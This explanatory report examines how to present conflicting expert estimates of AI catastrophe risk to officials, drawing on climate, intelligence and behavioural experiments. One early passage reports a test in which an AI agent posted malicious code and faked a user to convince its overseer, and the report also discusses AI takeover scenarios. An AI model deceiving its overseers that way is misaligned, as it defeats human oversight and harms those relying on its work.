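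The podcast's host chose the guests, so the counts of 87 and 106 don't measure how opinion divides in the field. Some of the statements are eight years old. The interviews may also be poorly suited to finding conflicts over values, because speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated and the language models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues reply that the adversarial collaboration also found little moral conflict. But that project asked people to forecast a catastrophe, and values have little bearing on a forecast, though they matter more when a minister has to decide how much risk to accept.

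### Two reviewers of the 2023 discussion paper

Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan both reviewed the British government's 2023 discussion paper. In November 2026 they set out their current views a day apart.

Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'*, by the journalist Shivaune Field (2026), quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals control what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and that he hopes the chance is lower because governments may slow development.

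Paul Christiano's main reason for concern is that AI may soon automate AI research and improve very quickly, while nobody has a reliable way to control the result. Current training rewards systems for scoring well, not for wanting what people want. He described a test in which an AI agent posted malicious code and then created a fake user to persuade the person in charge that it was acceptable. He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the leading laboratories' security is too weak to stop others from stealing very powerful systems, which would make it harder for the laboratories to slow down. He put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and much higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down.

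Narayanan sets out his position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). He and his co-authors think AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on the technology. For example, a drug that AI discovers in a week still needs clinical trials. They want institutions to reform, and they think governments have neglected resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm when AI systems are misused or fail.

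Summarising this as "AI is overhyped" would be unfair. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They and Bommasani also take the automation of AI research seriously, but they doubt that it is close because AI does much better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones, and because expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for them. They plan to repeat this test with newer models.

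This test is a good candidate for a crux. Kapoor and colleagues should expect faster progress if AI agents start writing papers that experts accept, and Christiano should expect a slower takeoff if several more generations of models fail to do so. Whatever the result, they could still disagree about whether a superintelligent system needs the cooperation of slow human institutions to gain power.

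Christiano gives a probability of takeover, while Kapoor and colleagues describe what limits AI's effects. A briefing that presented them as "high risk" and "low risk" would attribute to Kapoor and colleagues an estimate of takeover risk that they don't give.

People are bad at naming their opponents' camps. Kapoor and colleagues use "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and apply the label to many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. Christiano would probably reject it, since he hopes governments will change the outcome. Journalists can distort a position too. According to the subheading of *Driverless*, a top researcher says AI "will probably kill most of us". In the lecture, Christiano called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover. He also called an AI accident the most likely cause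 of death for most of the audience, but the most likely cause can still have a probability well below 50%.

### How camps mislead officials

Researchers who want a clear contrast tend to leave out the middle. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited skeptics who put the risk from AI below 1% and concerned participants whom it expected to put it above 10%. The median AI expert in its tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, and so was unlikely to be chosen for either group. Even so, the two groups' estimates nearly overlapped, since the highest among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. A writer who describes camps should give each camp's range of estimates and say how many experts fit neither camp, or both.

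Describing two camps also suggests that they are equal in size. The institute chose 11 people for each side, so the equal numbers don't show how many experts hold each view. A writer can take each camp's reasons from a small, intensive project, but needs a broad survey with a known response rate to estimate its size. Without such a survey, the writer should say that the sizes are unknown.

Experts can come to identify with their camps. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements which now rest mostly on forecasts and causes may harden into conflicts over values, which evidence cannot resolve. One possible early sign comes from the adversarial collaboration, where one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This may only mean that people trust their peers to notice important evidence, or it may mean that they follow the group. It helps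 to name a camp after its belief, such as "expects control methods to keep up", instead of after its members, so that an expert can change camps without seeming to defect.

Ministers can pick the camp they like, and this is the hardest problem to fix. A minister who dislikes regulation could cite Narayanan to justify doing nothing, and one who wants a pause could cite Christiano without mentioning that he gives about even odds. Writers can make such selective citation harder by including what each camp wants governments to do. Narayanan and his co-authors, for example, want serious reform of institutions, so they do not support doing nothing.

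A briefing should present experts' points of agreement before their differences, since officials can often act on those points straight away. Most of Field's respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

To be fair, an account should also inform officials of the interests of people on every side, although having an interest doesn't make someone wrong. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the factions in the AI debate, warns that some are motivated by revenue and others by national security, and that lawmakers may not notice these motives. Christiano has recently joined OpenAI's board, though he told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published their essay to launch a non-profit that will do research based on their view.

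Before publishing, the writers should send each description to a few members of the camp and ask whether they recognise themselves in it. If the writers disagree with an objection, they can print it under the objector's name, as some intelligence reports do with dissents. They should also date each description, because in 2023 three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates within two months as governments began to react to AI.

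## How officials and other readers respond to conflicting estimates

Researchers have tested several formats that could suit an AI briefing, using forecasts about climate, insurance losses and aid programmes. Officials took part in some of these experiments, while others tested insurers, students or the public. None of the experiments described here used estimates of AI risk.

### Climate negotiators in Paris

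The most relevant test took place at COP21, the UN climate conference in Paris in 2015. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries for *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (2017). About half were active negotiators, and eight of those led their delegations. Each policymaker gave probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100: below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C. The interviewers then showed them 30 climate models’ forecasts for one path of future emissions and asked for the four probabilities again.

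Each policymaker saw one of three charts, chosen at random.

- The first had a box covering the middle 90% of the predictions, with a line at the mean.
- The second also had a dot for each model outside the box.
- The third had a dot for every model.

Most policymakers (61%) moved their answers part of the way towards the forecasts, while 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly and 18% didn't change any of their four answers. On average, policymakers' second answers were still closer to their first answers than to the models' forecasts.

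Seeing every model seems to have helped. Answers were 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to move closer to the forecasts with the third chart than with the first, depending on how the researchers analysed the data. Showing dots for only the outlying models made no difference.

This is the best evidence from real officials for printing every expert's estimate, but it is limited. The effect appeared on only one of the four measures that Bosetti and her team used, and it didn't appear for warming above 4°C, the most extreme outcome and so the one most like an AI catastrophe.

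The team repeated the experiment with European business students who had prepared for months for a simulated climate negotiation. The students began with similar beliefs but moved further towards the models, and the choice of chart made no difference to them. A researcher who tested only students would have concluded that the format didn't matter.

Policymakers may have moved less because they were more confident in their first answers. Their median confidence was 5 out of 7, compared with 4 for the students. Negotiators stayed further from the forecasts than other policymakers did, and the researchers suggest they may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. However, many policymakers could evidently separate what they believed from what their governments were signing, since the median policymaker gave only an 8% chance of warming staying below 2°C while the conference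 was agreeing to keep it "well below" that level.

Sticking to a first answer is sometimes reasonable. In a preprint, the researchers called it rational to adopt the models' forecasts unless a person had private information. In the journal version, they accepted that people who knew about controversies over the forecasts could reasonably trust their own views more. That argument is stronger for AI, since nobody has a tested model of how a catastrophe would happen. An official may be right not to change their mind after reading a survey of AI experts. Whether officials can describe what the experts think is therefore a better test of an AI briefing than whether they change their minds.

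Only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, and the researchers had to rescale the rest. If people who negotiate over climate forecasts struggle with this, anyone briefing ministers on AI shouldn't expect them to combine several probabilities themselves.

### How aid officials use new evidence

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors would pay to learn research findings and changed their beliefs after learning them. This contrasts with the emerging consensus, reported in *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics*, that policymakers are highly averse to changing their beliefs.

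In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied 400 people recruited mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Only 21% were policymakers (government officials), while 40% were practitioners such as development bank staff and 39% were researchers. Participants estimated how much an aid programme would raise school enrolment, saw hypothetical results from two studies and then estimated again.

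The policymakers expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain about them, although they knew less about the programmes. All three groups tended to give more weight to results that were better than they had expected. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the new evidence and 1 means adopting it, good news raised the weight by about 0.17. When Vivalt and Coville left out answers outside the scale, the increase was only 0.05 to 0.08, which could be chance.

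Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error, though the evidence for this was weaker. In a simulation based on these results, a typical participant who read six studies would expect an effect 9% larger than a perfectly consistent reader would, and their plausible range would be 31% narrower.

If officials treat a low estimate of AI risk as good news, they might give the superforecasters' median more weight than the AI experts'. That is speculative, because good news in this experiment meant that a programme worked, not that a danger was small.

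The amount of detail also affected how much weight people gave the information. In a warm-up exercise about temperature, some participants saw only a best estimate. Other groups saw progressively more detail, starting with a confidence interval, then adding the middle half of the values, then the highest and lowest values. People who saw everything gave the information about 0.1 more weight than those who saw only the best estimate, or the best estimate with a confidence interval. Most of this increase came from adding the middle half of the values, and the highest and lowest values added little.

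This supports giving the middle half of experts' estimates as well as the median. But a temperature is much easier to picture than a small probability of catastrophe, and a larger change in readers' beliefs isn't necessarily an improvement.

Vivalt and Coville also asked 308 participants to divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and told them that one person's choices would be carried out. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less and research 5.7 points more, though the second result was less robust. A wide spread of AI risk estimates might likewise lead officials to fund research before they pay for an expensive safeguard.

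Another of their experiments tested a different way to convey precision, with 877 online workers instead of officials. The workers used tokens to bid for study results that varied in precision. A perfectly consistent bidder would have offered about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise.

| How the participants learned the precision | Most precise result | Least precise result |
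|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 22 tokens | 17 tokens |
| Number of people studied | 26 tokens | 15 tokens |

The number of people studied was easier to use, though the bids were still far too similar. An AI briefing should give the number of experts who answered, but that number could also mislead, because a large survey can measure the median opinion precisely even when that opinion is badly wrong about the risk.

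Officials may give more weight to one trusted adviser than to the whole distribution of estimates, however well it is presented. Vivalt, Coville and Kc, in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between programmes with different kinds of support. According to World Bank slides on the study, the sample was 156 policy professionals from five workshops. These policymakers would accept an effect on enrolment 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. For comparison, the average effect of cash transfers across 36 earlier studies was 4.4 points.

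### A president and a coin toss

In spring 2011, American intelligence officials were debating whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser describe the episode in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015). The officials' estimates ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%. President Barack Obama found the discussion confusing and treated the odds as 50-50. He ordered a raid, and bin Laden was there.

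Fifty-fifty was near the bottom of the estimates, so it was probably more an expression of ignorance than a summary of the advice. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that analysts can always condense a range of probabilities into one figure. They think advisers should separately explain how much new information might change it.

The coin toss probably did little harm here. Obama was willing to order the raid at 50%, so an estimate of 70% would hardly have stopped him. Treating AI risk as a coin toss would do far more harm. If a minister read the tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3% and concluded that the risk was "fifty-fifty", that figure would be about 17 times the higher median and 130 times the lower one. A briefing on a small probability should therefore state its rough size in the first sentence, before describing the disagreement.

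This is only one decision, and unlike ministers considering AI risk, Obama could learn within days whether his advisers had been right.

### Insurers whose advisers disagree

Advisers may contradict one another, as Obama's did, or agree that they are unsure. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) compared the two situations in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, a study of 80 people working in American insurance, most of them actuaries. They asked each person to set a yearly premium for a house that would generate $100,000 in claims if a fire, flood or hurricane severely damaged it. Two risk-modelling firms supplied the probabilities.

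| What the firms estimated | Average one-year premium | Premium above the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1% | $1,281 | 28% |
| Both between 0.5% and 2% | $1,596 | 28% |
| One 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 | 33% |

Premiums were 25% higher when the firms agreed on a range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% higher when they contradicted each other. The difference between those two increases was not statistically significant. Cabantous and colleagues concluded that insurers dislike both kinds of uncertainty.

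The last column, which is not in the paper, suggests a simpler explanation for much of the increase. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who averaged the two estimates would expect to lose $1,250 instead of $1,000. Premiums would then rise by 25% even if insurers did not dislike uncertainty.

The researchers tried to allow for this, but they subtracted $1,125 from the premiums instead of $1,250. With the correct figure, the average margin in dollars is still higher for the range ($857) and the conflict ($823) than when both firms said 1% ($632). So some dislike of uncertainty may remain, but less than the headline percentages suggest.

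The insurers' opinion of their advisers is more useful for AI. For house fires, all of the insurers considered the firms competent when both estimated 1%, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, 66% considered the firms competent when they agreed and 69% when they disagreed, so disagreement did not make the firms seem less competent. About half of the insurers thought it unusual for two firms to agree on an exact probability for a hurricane.

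Professionals seem to hold disagreement against experts mainly when they think the experts should know the answer. Insurers, for example, have plenty of data on house fires but much less on severe hurricanes. Data on AI catastrophe is also scarce, but a minister new to the subject may not realise this. A briefing can reduce the damage to experts' credibility by explaining the lack of data before presenting their conflicting estimates.

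### Students and the public

Other experiments suggest that people usually dislike conflict more than imprecision. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two vague sources that agreed over two that conflicted, even when both pairs were equally informative. When the possible outcome was bad, though, preferences were split almost evenly, and people preferred conflict if the bad outcome was likely, perhaps because one source offered hope. They found conflicting sources less credible whether the outcome was good or bad, so the loss of credibility is a bigger concern for an AI briefing than the dislike of conflict.

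The dislike may also depend on seeing both formats side by side. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between small certain sums and larger uncertain ones. They treated two sources giving chances of 25% and 75% much like a range of 25–75%. They overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting estimates only when they had to choose directly between those and the range. The stakes were low. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023), which appears to report the same experiment, describes choices between a certain $5 and uncertain prizes of up to $120. A minister normally sees one version of a briefing, so a preference that appears only in comparisons may not matter much.

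Benjamin and Budescu (2018) tested what readers conclude from conflicting forecasts in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*. They gave 130 students pairs of expert projections of sea-level rise at Californian ports over 50 years. Each student saw three pairs, all spanning 10 to 40 inches, and estimated the likely range for each pair.

| The two projections | Width of the students' range | Confidence (1 to 7) |
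|---|---|---|
| Both 10–40 inches | 23.3 inches | 4.3 |
| 10 inches and 40 inches | 21.7 inches | 3.8 |
| 10–25 inches and 25–40 inches | 20.1 inches | 4.0 |

The students' best guesses were about 25 inches whatever the format. But their ranges were always narrower than the experts' 30-inch spread, and narrowest when each expert gave a separate range. They rated the agreed range best on qualities such as credibility and completeness, and the two conflicting figures worst.

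A second study had 937 participants, most of them members of the public. Their best guesses were 2.2 inches below the experts' midpoint of 25 inches when the experts agreed on a range, and 3.7 inches below it when the experts gave conflicting figures. The conflict therefore led people to expect a somewhat smaller rise. If readers of an AI briefing reacted the same way, conflicting estimates would make them take the higher ones less seriously.

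Benjamin and Budescu also varied how the experts' ranges fitted together. Participants rated overlapping ranges much as they rated agreement, and ranges that only touched or had a gap between them much as they rated conflict.

Real AI estimates can look like a standoff or like a broad disagreement with a lot of shared ground, depending on which study a writer charts. The two groups' final ranges in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did not overlap, while those in the 2022 tournament overlapped heavily. A writer who uses the 2023 ranges should therefore explain that the organisers chose people with opposing views.

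### Ranges, words and trust

Officials who commission a briefing may worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers distrust it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

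| What readers saw | Trust in the number (1 to 7) | Trust in the writers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no significant effect on either kind of trust, while the verbal warning reduced trust in the number by one point. The warning also slightly reduced trust in the writers, though that effect did not appear in the second experiment. AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, summarised the paper as showing that it is "fine" to express uncertainty to the public in numbers.

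That summary is fair for statistics like unemployment, but it may not hold for AI catastrophe. The experiments covered facts about the past and present, not forecasts. The range for unemployment was also only about 5% either side of the estimate, whereas AI experts differ by factors of hundreds or more. The verbal descriptions of uncertainty may have done badly because they didn't show how large the uncertainty was. A sentence such as "experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control" also leaves out how widely they disagree.

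Readers were also poor at noticing how much uncertainty there was. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues made the range half as wide for some people and twice as wide for others, and changed the word "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". None of this significantly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. A writer who wants readers to notice that AI estimates span several orders of magnitude should say so in words as well as printing the range.

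Ranges also leave readers free to choose the part they like. *Seeing What You Want to See*, by Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues, found that people's prior beliefs about subjects like climate change affected which values within a range they considered most likely. The effect shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A sceptical minister told that estimates run "from 0.1% to 50%" can assume that most experts are near 0.1%, and a worried one can assume that most are near 50%. Showing how the estimates are distributed within the range makes both mistakes harder.

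But a range won't protect a forecast that threatens people's interests. Benjamin and Budescu describe a North Carolina report that projected a 39-inch rise in sea level by 2100, with a range of 15 to 55 inches. Local groups who feared economic ruin campaigned against it, and the authorities banned policies based on such projections. Benjamin and Budescu blame excessive precision, but the report gave a wide range, and the opponents were probably more concerned about its effect on property values.

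### When a quotation outweighs a count

Briefings that describe camps of experts usually explain or quote each side, which can make a lopsided disagreement look even. Derek Koehler tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). His participants, who were not officials, saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side.

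The comments made it harder for people to tell which issues the experts largely agreed on and which divided them. People who read the comments also thought there was less agreement overall. On the issues with strong agreement, they were less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy. A lack of information can't explain the mistake, because these readers had the full count in front of them.

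This is a serious problem for reporting by camps, because the format's purpose is to give each side's reasons. Koehler's participants at least had a count of the experts on each side, whereas the 2026 International AI Safety Report gives no such count for its two positions on loss of control.

Writers can still reduce the effect by presenting a distribution from a broad survey before describing the camps, and by stating that the number of paragraphs each camp gets doesn't reflect its size. These precautions are reasonable, but Koehler's results don't show that they would be enough.

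### Choosing a format for the task

No single format did best in all these experiments, partly because the researchers asked readers to do different things.

| What the official needs to do | Format the evidence favours | Main doubt for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how far experts differ | A dot for each expert, with the median and middle half | The COP21 effect appeared on one measure, and AI estimates are far more spread out than climate models |
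| Judge how uncertain one figure is | A numerical range, with its width explained in words | The trust experiments used present-day facts |
| Understand why experts differ | Camps with reasons, after a distribution | Balanced explanations can hide unequal support |
| Decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost | The share of experts above the break-even point | None of these experiments tested this format |

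The median on its own was not the best format for any of these tasks, although it is the easiest figure to remember. It works best as the first number in a briefing, followed immediately by the distribution, because it can stop a minister from treating a risk of a few percent as an even chance.

Results from real officials deserve the most weight, even though there are few of them. In the COP21 experiment, climate negotiators and students who had studied the same subject reacted differently to the same charts. But the negotiators had years of experience with forecasts from the UN's climate panel. Most ministers reading about AI lack similar experience, and they may be less attached to their first answers or more easily confused.

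A government could test its briefing before publishing it. It could randomly assign about 100 officials to see the tournament's results as two medians, as a dot chart, or as two camps with their reasons. It could then ask them roughly what share of the AI experts gave a risk above 1%, why the groups disagreed, and whether they would fund a particular safeguard. Researchers could check the answers to the first two questions even though nobody knows the true risk. The answers to the third would show whether the format alone can change a decision.

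## Rules from climate science and intelligence, applied to an AI briefing

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have spent decades briefing governments on questions that experts dispute, and both professions have written rules for doing so. Some would improve an AI briefing straight away. Others depend on things AI risk lacks, mainly good evidence and models that most experts accept.

### The climate panel's four scales

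The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate science for 195 governments. Its rules on uncertainty come from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for workshop participants, still cites that note. Scientists who follow the note use four scales.

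| Scale | What the scientists judge | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Its type, amount, quality and consistency | Limited, medium, robust |
| Agreement | How far it points to the same conclusion | Low, medium, high |
| Confidence | Whether a finding is valid, given the evidence and agreement | Very low, low, medium, high, very high |
| Likelihood | The probability of an outcome | Seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%) |

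The scientists rate evidence and agreement first. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they add a level of confidence or a likelihood. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings and explain them.

Likelihood terms are meant for findings in which scientists have high or very high confidence, so "exceptionally unlikely" should never mean "we have no idea". Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell scientists not to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. President Obama used "fifty-fifty" in roughly that way before the bin Laden raid.

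Every key finding needs a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how the scientists judged the evidence. The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so it suggests that each scientist write down a personal estimate before the discussion starts.

Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* notes criticism that scientists applied the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between them are unclear. The likelihood terms also overlap. "Unlikely" means 0–33%, which includes the whole range for "exceptionally unlikely".

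Governments can also exploit the scales, because they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes how Saudi Arabia's delegates used the scales to slow down a 2021 approval session. For example, they objected to the word "unequivocally" and argued that "dominant" was not one of the panel's official terms. Governments have no vote on the text of the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's findings, so AI writers could borrow the scales with less risk that governments would exploit them.

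### The sea-level range that left out fast-moving ice

The best-known criticism of the IPCC's approach concerns its 2007 report, which came out before the current guidance. The summary for policymakers projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. That range left out the possibility that ice sheets in Greenland and West Antarctica would slide into the sea much faster, because the models could not yet represent the process.

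*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the drive for consensus had hidden the most dangerous outcomes. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* quotes it at length. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. Yet the 2007 report's range for sea-level rise was narrower than the previous report's and had a lower upper end, so the numbers looked more certain even though scientists had become less sure about the ice sheets.

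The summary did mention that ice sheets might contribute more. Oppenheimer and colleagues replied that policymakers remember numbers and forget caveats. They thought the IPCC could have asked experts for their own estimates where the models failed, or had competing teams write short reports on subjects like ice sheets.

In a letter summarised in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), critics accused them of "several misleading statements", including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the scientists to understate the risk. The dispute over motives is hard to settle from outside. But whatever the scientists' reasons for leaving out rapid ice movement, a sea wall designed for a 59 cm rise would be too low if the ice moved quickly.

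The 2010 guidance responded to this kind of problem by encouraging, but not requiring, scientists to describe unlikely outcomes with severe effects, using numbers where possible.

Writers on AI risk can make the same mistake in two ways. Reporting only the AI experts' median of 3% for extinction leaves out the quarter of them who answered 12% or more. Giving numbers only for the subjects that are easiest to forecast can also draw attention away from a risk. The 2026 International AI Safety Report includes probabilities for faster AI progress but none for loss of control, so a minister looking for numbers will remember the less alarming subject.

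### Probability words in intelligence reports

British and American intelligence analysts mostly express probabilities in words, and each government publishes a scale that defines them. According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts avoid numbers because readers might think a judgement more precise than it is. The American rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies.

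Both scales have seven bands and work badly for very small probabilities. The table translates three estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The first two are medians from the 2022 tournament, and the third comes from the follow-up survey in which members of the public answered in odds.

| Scale | Superforecasters, 0.38% | AI experts, 3% | Public, 1 in 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
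| UK | Remote chance | Remote chance | Remote chance |
| US | Below the lowest band | Almost no chance, or remote | Below the lowest band |
| IPCC | Exceptionally unlikely | Very unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely |

The highest of these estimates is 900,000 times the lowest, and a British analyst would use the same phrase for all three. The difference matters for extinction, because a 3% chance would justify far more spending than a 1 in 30 million chance, though it may not matter for a question such as whether a foreign leader will resign this year. "Almost no chance" is also a strange description of a 3% risk that everyone dies. A writer should therefore give the numbers for any AI risk below about 5%, even if the rest of the briefing uses words.

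The rules on confidence are more useful for AI. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, how thoroughly they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain what is still uncertain and, where appropriate, how they could become more confident.

American intelligence analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This is sensible, because someone who reads "we have low confidence that an attack is unlikely" could easily think an attack is likely. The analyst should write that an attack is unlikely and explain in a separate sentence that the evidence for this is poor.

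The UK guidance warns against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without making it clear. By that standard, a British analyst would have to rewrite the UN panel's statement that the gap between AI's capabilities and its safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

ODNI also requires analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones. Under that rule, the International AI Safety Report would have had to explain why "low-likelihood" became "modest-likelihood" in 2025, and why three positions on loss of control became two in 2026.

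### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

American intelligence agencies can also record a dissent from a joint report. A famous example is in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), which they wrote shortly before Congress voted on whether to authorise war.

"Most agencies" judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed because it thought the evidence was inadequate, and the report gave its reasons at the end of the key judgements. Other agencies believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but INR thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets.

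INR relied partly on technical experts at the Department of Energy, who had concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The people with the most relevant knowledge therefore disagreed with what "most agencies" believed. An AI briefing that reports what "most experts" think can likewise put the best-informed people in the minority if few of those experts have studied the risk.

INR's other dissent was much harder to find. The agencies reported on page 24 that Iraq had been trying to buy uranium abroad, including in Africa. INR called the African claims "highly dubious", but only in an annex on page 84. President George W. Bush then used the claim about Africa in his State of the Union address in January 2003.

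Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, later said that she and the president had not known of any concerns about the claim. She described the dissent as a standard footnote "59 pages away from the bulk" of the report (White House, *Press Gaggle with Ari Fleischer and Dr. Condoleeza Rice*, 2003). When reporters asked a week later how the two could have missed it, an official answered that she and the president "did not read footnotes in a 90-page document" (White House, *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2003).

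One reader, Secretary of State Colin Powell, did act on the dissents. He left the uranium claim out of his speech to the UN Security Council a week after Bush's address, and he told the council that experts disagreed about the tubes. INR was part of his department, so he did not depend on a footnote to learn its view.

The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the secret report with the version the CIA published a week before the vote. For the public version, the CIA removed the dissents and the box of confidence levels, and wrote "most analysts" where agencies disagreed. It also cut "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, so opinions read as facts.

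Recording dissent also doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. The report stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and no agency dissented from that claim in the key judgements. After the invasion, nobody found stockpiles of either.

Congress responded in 2004 with a law on standards of analysis, which led to ODNI's directive. The directive requires analysts to bring significant disagreements to their readers' attention but does not specify where in the document. Placement matters for AI because the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes the disagreement about loss of control on page 76 and leaves it out of the executive summary.

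### Which rules suit AI risk

Recorded dissent suits AI risk because a dissenter needs neither a probability nor a model that others accept. But experts rarely record their dissent unless someone asks them to. The IPCC allows formal minority reports on its summaries, but these are rare, according to *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (2022), another chapter in the book about the IPCC. The advisory panel for the interim International AI Safety Report had a similar option, and only one member's comments appeared. Writers should therefore ask every contributor which sentences they would change, and print serious objections next to those sentences.

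An AI briefing could also follow the IPCC's practice for review comments. The panel's scientists must answer every outside comment, and the panel publishes the comments and answers with the report. If the International AI Safety Report did this, readers could see what AI companies had asked the writers to change.

The IPCC's evidence and agreement scales also suit an AI briefing. For extinction from AI, evidence is limited and agreement is low, so under the IPCC's rules the writers would report those two ratings without a confidence level or a likelihood. This guards well against false precision but, like "insufficient evidence to rule out" in the British government's 2023 paper, doesn't indicate how large the risk is.

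A writer can get round this by separating claims about the risk from claims about the experts. The evidence is excellent for "The median of 29 AI experts was 3%", which is a claim about what people answered, but poor for "The chance of extinction is 3%", which is a claim about the risk. An official can use the first claim as long as nobody shortens it to the second.

Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend rating a cause and its effect separately. The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration agreed that AI would probably outperform people in most fields by 2100, but disagreed about whether a catastrophe would follow. A briefing that gave one rating for both claims would hide their agreement on the first.

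The IPCC's pursuit of consensus is harder to transfer. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* describes the philosopher Boaz Miller's three conditions for treating a consensus as a sign of knowledge. The experts should share standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence should support the same conclusion, and the experts should come from varied backgrounds.

AI risk does badly on the first two conditions, because superforecasters and AI experts rely on different kinds of argument and the evidence does not yet point clearly in either direction. The third condition is partly met, but the same people keep appearing in different assessments. If AI experts announced a consensus figure for the risk of extinction, officials should ask what had changed before trusting it.

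### A proposal for consensus at NeurIPS

Rishi Bommasani, who later wrote an essay on AI policy with Kapoor and Narayanan, thinks AI researchers should try to build consensus anyway. His paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, lead the effort. He regards the International AI Safety Report as the best summary of the evidence, but thinks its writers are already too busy to build consensus as well.

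He suggests three inexpensive trials:

- a working group that meets throughout the year and reports to the conference
- a special track for papers that survey researchers' views or try to explain conflicting evidence
- debates on disputed subjects, with surveys before and after the conference

Bommasani expects the objection that AI researchers are too divided. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC brought them together, so AI researchers should at least try. He adds that people with opposing views can still agree on some things, such as the need for better ways to measure AI systems. They can also agree on how to reduce their uncertainty.

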